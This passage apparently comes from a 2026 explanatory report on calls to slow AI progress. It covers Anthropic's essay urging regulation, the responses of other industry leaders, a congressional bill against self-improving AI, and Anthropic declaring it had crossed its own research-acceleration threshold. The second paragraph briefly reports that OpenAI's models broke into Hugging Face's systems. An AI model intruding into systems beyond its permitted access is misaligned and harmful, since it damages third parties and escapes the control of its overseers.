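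Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The dispute grew in September, when an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for regulation and asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the replies. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted a slower pace but thought companies could manage it themselves, as did Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended independent evaluators. President Donald Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

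Leaving the pace to the companies has a weakness, because any company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. In October, Anthropic was still improving its models at about twice the old rate while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. METR's visit ended less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to show whether the appeal would have any effect. Companies do sometimes stop voluntarily. In early September, OpenAI said it had paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That same month, Congressman Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

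A law of that kind would have to define where ordinary help ends and self-improvement begins, and the companies' figures show no clear boundary. Anthropic set its own threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It planned to have better protection against theft by then, and to be monitoring all of its AI development. In November, it announced in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of its next models. It had not decided how to respond, and said only that it was evaluating the implications.
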